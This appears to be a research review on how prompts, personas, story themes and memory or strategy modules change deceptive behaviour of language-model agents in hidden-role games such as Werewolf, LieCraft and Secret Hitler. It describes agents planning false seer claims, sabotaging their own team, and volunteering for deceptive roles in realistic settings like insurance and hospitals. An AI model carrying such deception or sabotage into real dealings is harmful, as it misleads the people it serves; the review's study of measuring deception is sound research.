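Suppose, for illustration, that rewording a description without changing its meaning shifts the certainty score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effect compares two descriptions, so wording adds a standard error of √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.071. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.023. Combining the two gives √(0.071² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.074, which widens the interval for the first wolf description from 0.119–0.209 to about 0.02–0.31. The effect would still be positive, but its size would be very uncertain.

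The wording of the system prompt may matter, judging by results from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. The first wolf description raised the model's emotional wording by 0.074, and the second lowered it by 0.024. The two descriptions aren't paraphrases, but the wolf is meant to pass unnoticed in both, so a study that used only one could have reported an increase or a decrease, depending on which it used.

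### Giving one player a different goal

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed a player's goal and left its role alone. They used the *Werewolf Arena* software with four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. In each game they gave one player, who could be a villager, the seer, the doctor or a wolf, one of three goals:

- **Benevolent.** The player tries to help its team win, as usual.
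- **Individualistic.** The player tries only to stay alive, whichever team wins.
- **Malevolent.** The player tries to make its own team lose.

They collected 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal, using the same benevolent games as the baseline for several roles. That makes 960 games with an altered goal. The software kept the wolves from killing the player in question on the first night.

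The village won about 71% of the baseline games, compared with 10% in WOLF, which used the same eight roles. The cause is unclear because the models, prompts and software all differed, but win rates from different Werewolf studies are evidently not comparable.

The next table shows in how many of the four models each altered goal produced a statistically significant change in the village's win rate.

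| Player with the altered goal | Individualistic | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Seer | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Doctor | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Werewolf | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Sabotage by a member of the village lowered the village's win rate in all 12 combinations, by as much as 57 points when the saboteur was the seer. Fauchard and colleagues made 32 comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two might look significant by chance, but chance can't explain a drop in all 12 combinations.

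The individualistic goal had a weaker effect. When a member of the village had it, the village's win rate fell by an average of 13.75 percentage points, though the change was usually not statistically significant. With 30 games per condition, a study would detect a drop of that size only about a fifth of the time, so the zeros in the table are poor evidence that the goal made no difference.

Night actions show more directly that the agents followed their new goals. As the doctor, Gemma protected itself 15% of the time with the usual goal and 70% of the time when its only goal was to survive. The self-protection rate at least doubled in the other three models too.

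The most surprising result is that the village's win rate fell from around 70% to 40% with Gemma and 33% with Qwen when one wolf had the individualistic goal. A wolf can survive to the end only if its team wins, so this goal is close to the usual one. Fauchard and colleagues report that these wolves kept their distance from their partners and never defended them. This may be why they did better, since a wolf that quickly defends an exposed partner draws attention to itself. In one *Werewolf Arena* debate, for example, both wolves made the maximum bid to speak after the seer exposed one of them, while the villagers bid 0 or 2.

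The result may not hold up, because the other two models showed no significant change and the study made many comparisons. If it does hold up, a small change in how a prompt describes a wolf's goal can double the wolves' chances of winning.

Fauchard and colleagues did not count lies, so their study doesn't show how much the deception rate changed. They did read samples of the agents' private reasoning, in which malevolent seers planned to earn trust with genuine inspections and then invent false ones. The seer is normally on the honest side, so this suggests that an agent's goal affects whether it lies more than the name of its role does.

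They also used software to group the agents' texts by similarity. Private reasoning fell into groups that largely matched the three goals, while public statements made under different goals overlapped. They conclude that the change of goal was mostly invisible to the other players. The grouping of private reasoning is weaker evidence of a change in strategy than it looks, because the agents often restated their instructions. One passage begins "My sole objective is survival", which would make it easy to group by goal even if the strategy that followed were the same. Deleting such sentences before grouping the texts would give a fairer test.

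Public speech did change in at least one respect, as Seers revealed their role in 36% of their statements with the usual goal, 20% with the individualistic goal and 22% with the malevolent one. The other players seem to have missed this, because they answered "no" more than 90% of the time when asked twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different goal.

*Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, an abstract from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project. It reports that agents with altered goals often achieved them. In the fuller study, however, agents whose only goal was to survive did not survive significantly more often.

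### The missing paraphrase test

No Werewolf or Mafia study appears to have reworded the players' prompts without changing their meaning. Costa and Vicente removed information, Cui and colleagues changed identity and goal together, and Fauchard and colleagues deliberately changed the goal. The effect of rewording alone on deception rates in Werewolf is therefore still unknown.

The best recent evidence on paraphrase comes from *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, where a result about moral dilemmas disappeared when the prompt was reworded. Moral judgments may be more or less sensitive to wording than lies are, so this is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate the effect on deception. The nearest figure for deception itself comes from *Evolving Deception*, where explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids by about a fifth. A paraphrase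 ought to have a smaller effect, because it doesn't change what the instructions mean, but no one seems to have tested this.

The test would need only 4,000 statements from one model. A team could write ten versions of a wolf prompt, have independent readers confirm that they mean the same, and run each version once at Cui and colleagues' 200 points. Running a single version ten times at the same points would supply the other 2,000 statements. If the rate of false statements varied no more between versions than between repeats, the rate would be robust to paraphrase at those points.

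Testing win rates would require complete games. Detecting a 20-point difference would take 95 games per version, so ten versions would take 950 games, about as many as Fauchard and colleagues played with altered goals.

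## Personas and the story told around the game

A system prompt can also give an agent a character and a setting. A wolf could be a cautious accountant or a boastful sailor, and the game could take place in a company instead of a village. Neither changes who knows what, who votes or how a side wins, so a player who cared only about winning would have little reason to play differently.

A persona differs from an assigned goal, such as surviving at any cost, but many persona descriptions mention motives and so come close to assigning a goal.

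### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to expect that characters and stories affect what a model says. A language model continues a text in a way that its training text makes likely. If the text begins by describing a speaker, the most likely continuation is what such a speaker would say. The training text also contains many plots, and a model tends to continue a plot it recognises. The paper mentions the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself. Models are surely familiar with the story of a werewolf hiding among villagers too.

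*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a chatbot as playing a set of possible characters, all consistent with the conversation so far, rather than settling on one at the start. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the person has it generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one.

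The prompt assigns an agent to the wolves' team but doesn't specify whether it should boldly claim to be the seer or quietly agree with everybody. A persona or story could make one of these more likely, and so change how much the agent lies and in what way.

Shanahan and colleagues go further and argue that a dialogue agent can't literally deceive anyone, since it has no beliefs or intentions of its own and can only play a character who has them. Researchers studying Werewolf don't need to settle this, because they can compare what a wolf says with the information in its prompt.

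A more important limit here is that the account mainly describes models before the further training that turns them into products, and that training may teach them to pursue a goal more consistently. Experimenters can test this by changing the story and keeping the rules. A model that works out its moves from the rules and payoffs should play much the same, while one that continues a familiar plot should play differently.

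### One investigation, three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, used three investigation games. A student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer diagnoses a computer fault, and a detective investigates a diamond theft in a mansion. Every game has four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between locations.

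The agents also had one of ten personas, such as "methodical" or "sociable", described the same way in every story. Ten personas, three stories, seven cases per story, three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) and three repeats make 1,890 sessions.

Wang and colleagues compared story and persona by the share of variance that each explains. A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose agents spend the following shares of their actions on talking:

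| | Medical story | Computer story |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable persona | 38% | 18% |
| Bookish persona | 32% | 12% |

1. The overall average is 25%. The variance is the average squared distance from it, (13² + 7² + 7² + 13²) / 4 = 109.
2. The averages for the two stories are 35% and 15%, each 10 points from 25%. The story therefore accounts for 10² = 100 of the 109, or 92%.
3. The averages for the two personas are 28% and 22%, each 3 points from 25%. The persona accounts for 3² = 9, or 8%.

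Changing the story changes the amount of talking by 20 points, about three times as much as the 6 points from changing the persona. The story explains 11 times as much variance because variance is calculated from squared differences. In real data, some of the variance also comes from chance and from the particular case.

In the experiment, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in how much agents read, talked and tested. Because variance is measured in squared units, the story's typical effect was roughly two to six times as large as the persona's. The only exception among the four actions was movement in Llama, where the persona explained 25% of the variance and the story 21%.

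Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the detective story. Wang and colleagues call these habits narrative priors and trace them to stereotypes in the training text, where doctors consult and detectives look for forensic evidence. The habits were often poor strategy. Reading was associated with success in the computer story, but in the medical story GPT-4o succeeded less often in sessions with more talking (a correlation of −0.29). The talking may not have caused the failures, since an agent may talk more because it is stuck.

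In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA". None of the habits weakened, and the share of actions spent talking in the medical story rose from 31% to 52%. The story's effect evidently did not depend on the action names. This adds to the doubts about the test in which Xu and colleagues renamed the roles.

Personas did matter within a single story. In the medical story, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But these effects rarely carried over to other stories. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story identified them in another 10.4% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing.

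Wang and colleagues suspected that a persona carries over from one story to another when its description names something the agent can do. They took the sociable persona, which "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and rewrote it to value "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". They measured consistency as the average correlation between the persona's behaviour in different stories, after subtracting the behaviour typical of each story. Removing the concrete words lowered this correlation from 0.22 to 0.01.

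The percentage overstates the result. The researchers estimate that randomly shuffling the persona labels produces a consistency above 0.33 one time in twenty, so 0.22 was already within the range of chance. The new description was also much harder to understand, so an agent may have ignored it. A second persona, whose consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37, gives better evidence. But the same persona had ranked ninth of ten for consistency in the main experiment, so the measure may be unstable or depend heavily on the model.

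These games are single-player and don't require lying, so the figures don't measure how much a story changes deception. The more general result, that a story affects which of the available actions an agent prefers, probably applies to Werewolf. A wolf chooses between accusing someone, defending a partner, claiming a role and keeping quiet, and all of these appear in stories that models have read. The finding about concrete words may apply too, but it is of limited help, because a persona that "claims to be the seer when accused" might lie consistently in every setting, but only because the prompt told it to.

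### Personas against payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests personas against incentives. Four agents, playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a group of citizens, each chose between a green action and a self-serving one. The researchers wrote 53 scenarios and varied whether the agents had personas and whether they saw the payoffs. In 12 scenarios, everyone acting selfishly was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice.

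With personas, agents almost never reached that outcome, even when they could see a table of every payoff. When agents had no personas and could see the payoffs, Qwen2.5 32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5 7B in 65%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did not reach it under any condition.

Only the prompt without a persona told the agent to "choose an action based on the payoff information provided", and this instruction may have produced much of the 90-point difference. A fair test of whether a persona can make an agent disregard its incentives would give both groups the same instruction.

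Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the personas. Across these wordings, the same scenario led to 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes on average, and sometimes to five. Some wordings were close to paraphrases, with "business leader" in place of "industrialist", but another told agents to maximise their payoff, and the average combines all seven. There is also no comparison with repeated runs of one wording, which would produce some variety by chance. The experiment therefore can't show how much paraphrasing alone changes outcomes, which Werewolf studies haven't tested either.

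The effect of a persona also depends on the model. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small models play a repeated game in which stealing always earns more than splitting in any given round. They used 20 personas, from a trusting student to an unemployed man in debt. Two of the models split in most sessions whatever the persona, while the other two, both versions of Google's Gemma, varied much more. An experimenter who tested only one of the steadier models might wrongly conclude that personas make no difference.

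The story told around a game can even reverse an effect. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) gave four small models the same payoffs in six settings, such as business, teamwork and international relations. When agents could exchange a message before each round, they changed their actions less from one round to the next in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. In five combinations, messages made them change their actions more, and all five had a social or team setting.

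Neither the investigation games nor these other experiments counted lies. The other experiments all used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading systems of late 2026 are far larger and may follow payoffs more reliably.

### Names and voices in Werewolf

The most direct evidence from Werewolf concerns the players' gender, which should be irrelevant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, ran 96 seven-player games with the Chinese model GLM-3. They then had the model repeat the agents' decisions at given points in the games with different information about gender.

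Removing an agent's own gender from its prompt changed more than half of its decisions in every role, except for the seer's choice of whom to inspect at night. When the researchers reversed the gender of all the other players, the guard protected the same player 35% of the time, the seer inspected the same player 64% of the time, and wolves kept the same vote about 37% of the time.

Some of these decisions would have changed even with the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues report no replays with the prompt unaltered, but when Li and colleagues ran such replays with a different model and system, at most about one decision in seven changed. The share that changed here is several times larger, so chance is unlikely to explain all the changes unless GLM-3 is unusually erratic.

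The agents also mention gender openly in their reasoning. In one example, a wolf notes that a player "is a female and could be a Villager" and decides to kill her. In another, a guard with no information about the wolves protects the only other male player. Across the games, wolves chose female victims more often and guards protected men more often.

After the reversal, agents gave all the other players the same trust scores as before in only about 12% of cases. This figure makes the change look larger than it was, because one changed score was enough to count as a difference. With six other players, if each score independently had a 70% chance of staying the same, all six would stay the same 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% of the time.

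In another 70 runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gender labels with first names such as Kenneth and Mildred. Adding a name to an agent's prompt changed over half of the votes in every role. They attribute the change to gender, which the model can infer from a name, but any added detail might have had a similar effect. Adding a neutral detail, such as a seat number or a favourite colour, would help to separate the effect of gender from the effect of adding any detail.

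Zhang and colleagues did not measure lying, so the deception rate may have stayed the same while the targets changed. A wolf that attacks Mildred instead of Kenneth will tell different lies the next morning, but not necessarily more. The results are a stronger reason for caution about single games and excerpts, where a different name might have led to another victim and another argument. *Werewolf Arena* gave its agents first names, as did Agarwal and colleagues. Shuffling the names between roles from game to game would at least stop the names from systematically favouring one side.

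Some developers want their agents to have a personality, because Werewolf is also entertainment. Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama (2024), in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs*, gave a Japanese agent based on GPT-4 five voices: a princess, speakers of the Kansai and Hiroshima dialects, an anime child called Anya and a popular avatar called Zundamon. In the paper's example, all five announce a vote for the same player as the agent without a character. The princess politely wonders whether she might vote for Agent 4, and Anya promises to defeat the werewolf. A voice can therefore change an agent's style without changing its vote, though one example can't show that this always happens.

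The agent's boldest lie, a claim to be the real seer, came from a rule that Sato and colleagues had written, not from the character or the language model. When the seer exposed it as a wolf, ordinary GPT-4 only denied the charge and asked the other players to believe it. The rule replaced that denial with the prepared claim. Ten people, most of them from the researchers' own laboratories, rated how deceptive the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.95 for the ordinary model and 4.00 for the agent with the rule.

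Someone who read only the transcript might credit the princess with a clever bluff. A study needs to check which part of the software produced a lie before attributing it to a persona. No Werewolf study appears to have tested whether a persona alone changes how often wolves lie.

### The same hidden-role game with ten themes

The best evidence on how a story affects deception comes from a game other than Werewolf. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed a five-player hidden-role game and wrote ten versions of it. One is a fantasy quest, and others concern an insurance company that can deny claims for profit, a hospital that can secretly favour some patients, and police officers who can abuse their power.

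At the start of each of three missions, players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. Defectors learn what everyone else chose and earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without being caught. The players pass round a shared hand of cards, and each secretly plays one. Even a cooperator may be forced to play a harmful card, so a defector can blame bad luck. The players then discuss what happened and may eventually accuse someone.

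Defectors in LieCraft volunteer for the role, so LieCraft measures how willing a model is to take on a deceptive role. Werewolf assigns the role, and the agent decides how to play it.

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, each of which played at least 30 games in every theme. The table shows how often six of them chose to defect. The realistic themes exclude a criminal one in which the moral positions are reversed and defecting may be the better choice.

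| Model | Fantasy | Average of eight realistic themes | Lowest and highest realistic theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 0.5% | 0% to 2% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 6% | 1% to 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 13% | 4% to 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 79% | 71% to 87% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 29% | 9% to 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 45% | 0% to 88% |

Thirty games of three missions give about 90 choices per model and theme, so chance could easily shift a rate by 10 points in either direction. Most of the differences here are much larger.

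A model's defection rate in one theme can be a poor guide to its rate in another. Gemma 3 27B never defected in the insurance theme but did so 88% of the time in the policing theme. The ranking of models can also reverse. Qwen2.5 defected more often than Gemma 3 27B in the fantasy theme (88% to 15%) but less often in the policing theme (13% to 88%). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the steadiest ranking, with the highest or second-highest rate in all ten themes.

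Olson and colleagues conclude that every model they tested was willing to take on unethical roles. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this conclusion depends almost entirely on the fantasy and criminal games, which account for over 90% of its defections if it made the same number of choices in each theme. Their finding that Claude was the most successful defector must also rest largely on those games.

The kind of deception is harder to compare across themes. Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the defectors' successful deceptive statements, and it labelled almost none of them as outright falsehoods. Most steered the discussion or blamed someone else. These results combine all the themes, so we can't tell whether a model that blamed others in the fantasy game did the same in the hospital game.

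### Whether a game licenses lying

The themes bear on a common objection to this line of research, which is that Werewolf players have agreed to be lied to, so a bluff in the game is no more dishonest than one in poker. A model that lies as a wolf may still be honest with a customer. Olson and colleagues describe this with a term from game studies, the "magic circle", inside which ordinary social rules don't apply.

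Their own results partly support the objection. Nine of the 12 models defected more often in the fantasy theme than in the realistic ones, by 6 to 75 percentage points. Averaged over all 12 models, the defection rate was 40% in the fantasy theme and 25% in the realistic ones. For a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the defection rate in a fantasy game would be a very poor guide to what it does in an insurance office.

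But the game frame can't be the only influence. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected nearly as often in realistic settings as in the fantasy one, and both Gemma models defected more often in the realistic settings. The models that behaved better may instead have been avoiding harm, since denying a sick person's claim hurts someone in a way that cheating on a quest doesn't. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add a realistic theme in which the deception is harmless, such as planning a surprise party, and a fantasy theme in which it does serious damage.

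The realistic themes are also still games, with roles, points and rounds. If the models recognised this, the comparison understates how much a game frame matters. A useful test would assign models the wolf role in Werewolf itself, under both a village story and a company story, and check their role claims against the record. Because the models couldn't avoid deceiving by choosing another role, the test would show whether the story changes how they lie, rather than only whether they volunteer to.

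*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) provides evidence from outside hidden-role games. It studied debates in which agents gave both public and off-the-record answers. The agents' roles and relationships affected how the two differed, although nobody had given them a hidden goal. The researchers don't call this covert deception, partly because agents sometimes openly named the social pressure when speaking off the record. But the results do suggest that a model's public and private statements can differ even when no game calls for deception.

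A lie told as role play can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that once an agent can affect the world, for instance by sending email, it matters less whether the agent is really acting for itself or only playing a character who does. An agent that plays a dishonest clerk when writing to a real customer would still mislead that customer.

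## Memory, reasoning and strategy modules around the model

Personas and stories change an agent's starting text, while scaffold modules add steps before it speaks. If a werewolf agent lies more with these modules than without them, the extra lies may come from the model or from a sentence that a programmer wrote into a module.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out | Its part in a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
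| Memory of past games | statements from earlier games and who won | advice for the current turn | can supply a lie, if a stored statement contains one |
| Private reasoning | the agent's role and the conversation | a plan that other players don't see | supplies none, but gives the model room to devise one |
| Role estimation | the conversation | a score for how likely each player is to hold each role | shows a wolf whom to target |
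| Strategy selector | the conversation, often with role estimates | one of several prepared instructions | supplies a lie if an instruction names one |
| Trained policy | several statements drafted by the model | the statement to make | decides how often the model's lies get used |

Most ablations of these modules measure only wins, and wolves can win without lying. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, ran a seven-player game with and without discussion. Wolves won 70% of the games with discussion and 94% of the games without it. They had no chance to lie in the silent games, but the silence hurt the village far more than it hurt them.

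### Choosing between support and attack

*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, by Nakamori, Huang and Cheng, contains the fullest ablation of a strategy selector in Werewolf. They kept the rules of *Werewolf Arena*, added two modules to its agent, and ran the modified agent on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

1. **Role estimation.** The agent writes down its evidence about another player, then scores that player from 0 to 4 on each of the four roles.
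2. **Strategy selection.** The agent reads a list of criteria and chooses Support or Attack. An agent under suspicion should choose Support, which draws less attention. If an opponent is already under suspicion, it should choose Attack. It chooses again after each night, debate and vote.
3. **Speaking.** The instruction for the chosen strategy goes into the agent's prompt.

The Attack instruction for wolves suggests that the agent "pretend to be the Seer to lower the authenticity of the real Seer", so the programmers supplied the lie and left its timing to the model.

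The captions in the paper's appendix list the instruction to pose as the seer under the villagers, but they almost certainly have the two teams swapped. According to the main text, the wolves may pose as the seer. The instructions captioned as the wolves' also mention "possible werewolves" and "possible teammates", and a wolf already knows who these are. Anyone who copied the prompts by their captions would give them to the wrong teams.

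The table shows how often each side won with GPT-4o mini when it had the modules and its opponents did not.

| Modules | Wolves' win rate | Villagers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Role estimation only | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Strategy selection only | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Nakamori and colleagues report 30 games for each set-up, but no whole number of wins in 30 games gives a win rate of 0.45 or 0.52. Both rates fit 29 games (13 and 15 wins), so perhaps one game failed in each of those set-ups.

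They conclude that their method is highly effective for wolves. The wolves' win rate rose from 0.40 to 0.60, but 30 games per set-up are too few to rule out chance. The other two set-ups give a better estimate of the selector's effect. The selector raised the wolves' win rate by 3 points when they had role estimates and by 12 when they did not, an average of 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +25. For villagers, the gains were 28 and 20 points, an average of 24, with an interval from about 7 to 41.

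The selector therefore had its clearest effect on the honest side. Even that effect may not carry over to other models, since the villagers running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with neither module.

Role estimation lowered the villagers' win rate by 7 percentage points with the selector and 15 without it, though this could be chance. Nakamori and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too inaccurate to help. When players scored a wolf, they gave about 30% of their points to the correct role, compared with 25% if they had scored all four roles equally.

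The study measured how much closer the other players came to identifying a wolf, using the change in the share of points that went to the correct role, but it did not count lies. After a wolf chose Attack, this share rose by 0.012 in games the villagers won and fell by 0.016 in games the wolves won. For wolves that always had the Attack instruction, it rose by 0.069 when the villagers won and by 0.007 when the wolves won.

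Nakamori and colleagues take this to mean that a well-timed attack arouses less suspicion. But under the criteria, a wolf should attack when somebody else is already under suspicion or when its own side is trusted. Suspicion of the wolf might have grown little at such moments whatever it said. Replaying the same moments with the Support instruction would separate the two explanations. Counting false seer claims under each set-up would show whether the selector also makes wolves lie more.

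### Built-in habits and a policy to correct them

The agent that Xu, Yu and colleagues built is now mainly of historical interest, but their work showed a problem that other studies of deception should check for. When GPT-4 played rock-paper-scissors 100 times, reasoning before each move, it correctly concluded every time that it should choose at random, but it clearly favoured rock.

They found similar habits in a Werewolf agent that estimated roles and then produced a single action:

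- On the first night, when wolves know nothing that sets the other players apart, they tended to kill Player 0.
- The doctor protected somebody else on the first night 38% of the time, although protecting itself was the better choice.
- When two players claimed to be the seer, villagers abstained from voting 69% of the time.

The last habit matters most for deception. If villagers usually abstain when two players claim to be the seer, a wolf can survive a clumsy false claim. Researchers could then mistake the villagers' indecision for skilful lying by the wolf.

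To correct such habits, Xu, Yu and colleagues had the language model draft three statements and trained a separate, smaller network to pick one. Each draft had to use a different strategy from the ones before it. In one example, a wolf could claim to be the seer and accuse the likely real seer, cast suspicion on two other players, or say very little. The network learned mainly from a reward of 100 points for winning and a penalty of 100 for losing. It received smaller rewards for events such as a successful kill, and none for lying or telling the truth.

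In this design the model writes the lies, but the scaffold strongly affects how often they reach the other players. Suppose a model without the scaffold would falsely claim to be the seer in 5% of its statements, but the request for different strategies makes one of every three drafts such a claim. If the scaffold picked drafts at random, the same model would make the claim 33% of the time. The rate could be much higher if training had led the selection policy to favor the claim because it wins games, or almost zero if training had led the policy to avoid it because it loses them.

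Xu, Yu and colleagues also built an agent that chose from 13 fixed actions, including "claim to be the Seer", so the programmers supplied the lie there too.

The full agent won 70% of its games as a wolf. Without the trained policy it won 61%, and the rate stayed the same when it also stopped drafting alternatives. Removing role estimation as well lowered the rate to 54%. Drafting alternatives apparently didn't help when the language model chose among them itself, which fits the finding about rock-paper-scissors. These win rates don't measure whether the wolves lied more.

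### What memory passes on

In their 2023 study, Xu and colleagues also used a memory of past games, which stored what players on both sides had said and a score for each statement. A winner's statement scored 1,000 minus the number of days the game lasted, and a loser's scored the number of days. In later games, the village side looked up statements from similar situations, and the model produced advice by comparing a low-scoring statement with several that had middling scores.

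The score depends only on the game's result, so a clumsy lie by a wolf that won would score far higher than a clever lie by a wolf that lost. A villager could also pick up a wolf's tactic from the shared store. Xu and colleagues write that villagers can learn to deceive from past games, but the example of advice they print only tells the agent to vote "based on your observation and analysis", which is too vague to teach it how to lie.

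Their ablation also provides little evidence about deception. They sampled 50 outputs from each version of the agent and had a person judge whether each was reasonable, meaning free of problems such as invented facts or forgotten roles. The complete agent scored best. But a convincing lie and an honest remark would both count as reasonable, so the score could stay the same even if the agent lied more or less often.

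In *WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025), agents consult past games only when they vote, so this kind of memory can't supply a lie for them to tell in public. Xia and colleagues tested the memory on villagers running on the model Doubao, with ten games per set-up. With memory, the villagers' accuracy in identifying other players' sides rose from 0.46 to 0.48 against wolves running on DeepSeek-V3 but fell from 0.89 to 0.66 against wolves running on GPT-4o mini. Xia and colleagues describe the results as an improvement, which the second comparison contradicts.

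In *Beyond What to Say*, by contrast, the lie comes directly from memory. The agent plays a five-player version of Werewolf that includes a "possessed" player, a human who sides with the wolf. Before each statement, it retrieves the three memory entries with the highest scores, where

score = similarity to the latest message × weight × a factor that shrinks with age.

For the possessed player, the programmers add a guideline for falsely claiming to be the seer and give it a weight of 1,000,000. An entry with a weight of 1 scores at most 1, even if it matches the latest message perfectly. The guideline would score 10,000 with a similarity of only 0.01, so the agent almost always retrieves it.

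The agent runs on a GPT-5.6 model and drafts several thoughts before speaking. A further step rates the drafts partly on whether they avoid contradicting earlier statements or revealing secrets, which helps the agent keep up the false claim. As with the prepared claim in Sato and colleagues' agent, a reader could not tell from the transcript alone where the false claim came from.

Memory doesn't always help an agent play better. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference that included Secret Mafia, a six-player version of the game. A team called RLGaming built an agent on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and reported its win rate at each stage:

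| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.7% |
| With a better prompt | 25.0% |
| With memory and role deduction added | 16.7% |
| After training on a stronger model's games | 45.0% |

All four rates are consistent with 60 games per version. If each version did play 60 games, the fall after adding memory could be due to chance, but the rise after training could not. A second team, Tungsten, also found that a memory module made Qwen3-8B play worse. The organisers conclude that such modules often make play worse unless the model has learned to use them. That conclusion may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

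Another RLGaming agent, on GPT-5 nano, received an organised record of the game, then explicit beliefs and goals, and then lessons from its own past games. Its win rate as a villager rose from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as Mafia stayed between 88% and 96%.

The additions may have changed how much the agent deceived even though its Mafia win rate held steady. An agent that already wins about nine games in ten has little room to improve, and it could have lied much more or much less without any visible effect on wins. Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to tell outright lies as Mafia, so a high win rate may have required little lying.

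### Private reasoning that becomes public

Wolves can use private reasoning to plan lies, but it also helps the village. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), removing free-form reasoning from a Werewolf agent lowered its performance, most noticeably the village's win rate. Villagers have more to work out, since wolves know from the start who is on which side.

For a wolf, it also matters whether the reasoning stays private. Tungsten's first agent in the Secret Mafia competition wrote its reply in one step, and as Mafia it often gave away its role. In the next version, the model wrote its analysis in a separate block, and the surrounding program passed only the public part to the other players. This stopped the leaks without any training. The model was the same in both versions, though the first might have made it look too honest or too incompetent to deceive.

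An agent's private reasoning is easily confused with its public statements. Nakamori and colleagues give an example of a wolf's statement in the debate that includes the remark "I can create disarray among Villagers". If the wolf said this in public, it confessed. More likely, the example comes from the agent's private reasoning, in which case no other player heard it and it would be wrong to count it as a public statement.

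### Hidden roles in Secret Hitler

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) studied both leaks and modules in the board game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are liberals, one is a fascist and one is Hitler, who sides with the fascist. In each round, the players vote on a president and a chancellor. The president secretly draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the other two. A player who enacts a fascist policy can therefore claim that the cards left no alternative. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have been enacted.

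After each round, Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B guess a fascist-side agent's role from what the agent had said and done. The agent scored 1 if the guess was "liberal" or "unknown", 0.5 if it mistook a fascist for Hitler or Hitler for a fascist, and 0 if it was right. An agent playing Hitler that drew the guesses "unknown", "liberal", "fascist" and "Hitler" over four rounds would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 62.5%.

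This score measures concealment, which isn't the same as lying. An agent that says almost nothing may keep drawing the answer "unknown" and score well without making a false statement. Bauer also suggests that weaker models may have succeeded by saying less.

Models trained to reason at length concealed their roles worse than Llama 3.3 70B did. One cause was that their private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat, especially with Qwen 3 32B. Sometimes a long chain of reasoning was cut off before its end marker, and the other players received it as speech. Bauer concludes that current systems are ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns. However, some of these failures were output-handling faults that better software could fix without changing the model. The study also covered only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the leading systems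 of late 2026.

The ablation tested Llama 3.3 70B separately with a memory of its earlier thoughts, step-by-step reasoning, a role-specific prompt and excerpts from a human strategy guide, and with some combinations of these. The model played more than 100 games under each set-up against four simple programs that tracked the other players' reputations.

Memory raised the overall win rate by only 0.7 points, to 56.5%. The other set-ups did worse than the plain agent, with drops of up to 23.2 points in the fascist roles. But memory lowered the agent's accuracy in identifying roles when playing as a liberal, from 43.1% to 38.8%.

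The large drop is less certain than it looks. With random roles, an agent plays the ordinary fascist in about 20 of every 100 games. If two set-ups each have 20 such games, their win rates can easily differ by 30 points by chance. With 40 games each, a 23-point difference would be borderline statistically significant. This drop was also the largest among a dozen comparisons, which makes it more likely to be partly due to chance.

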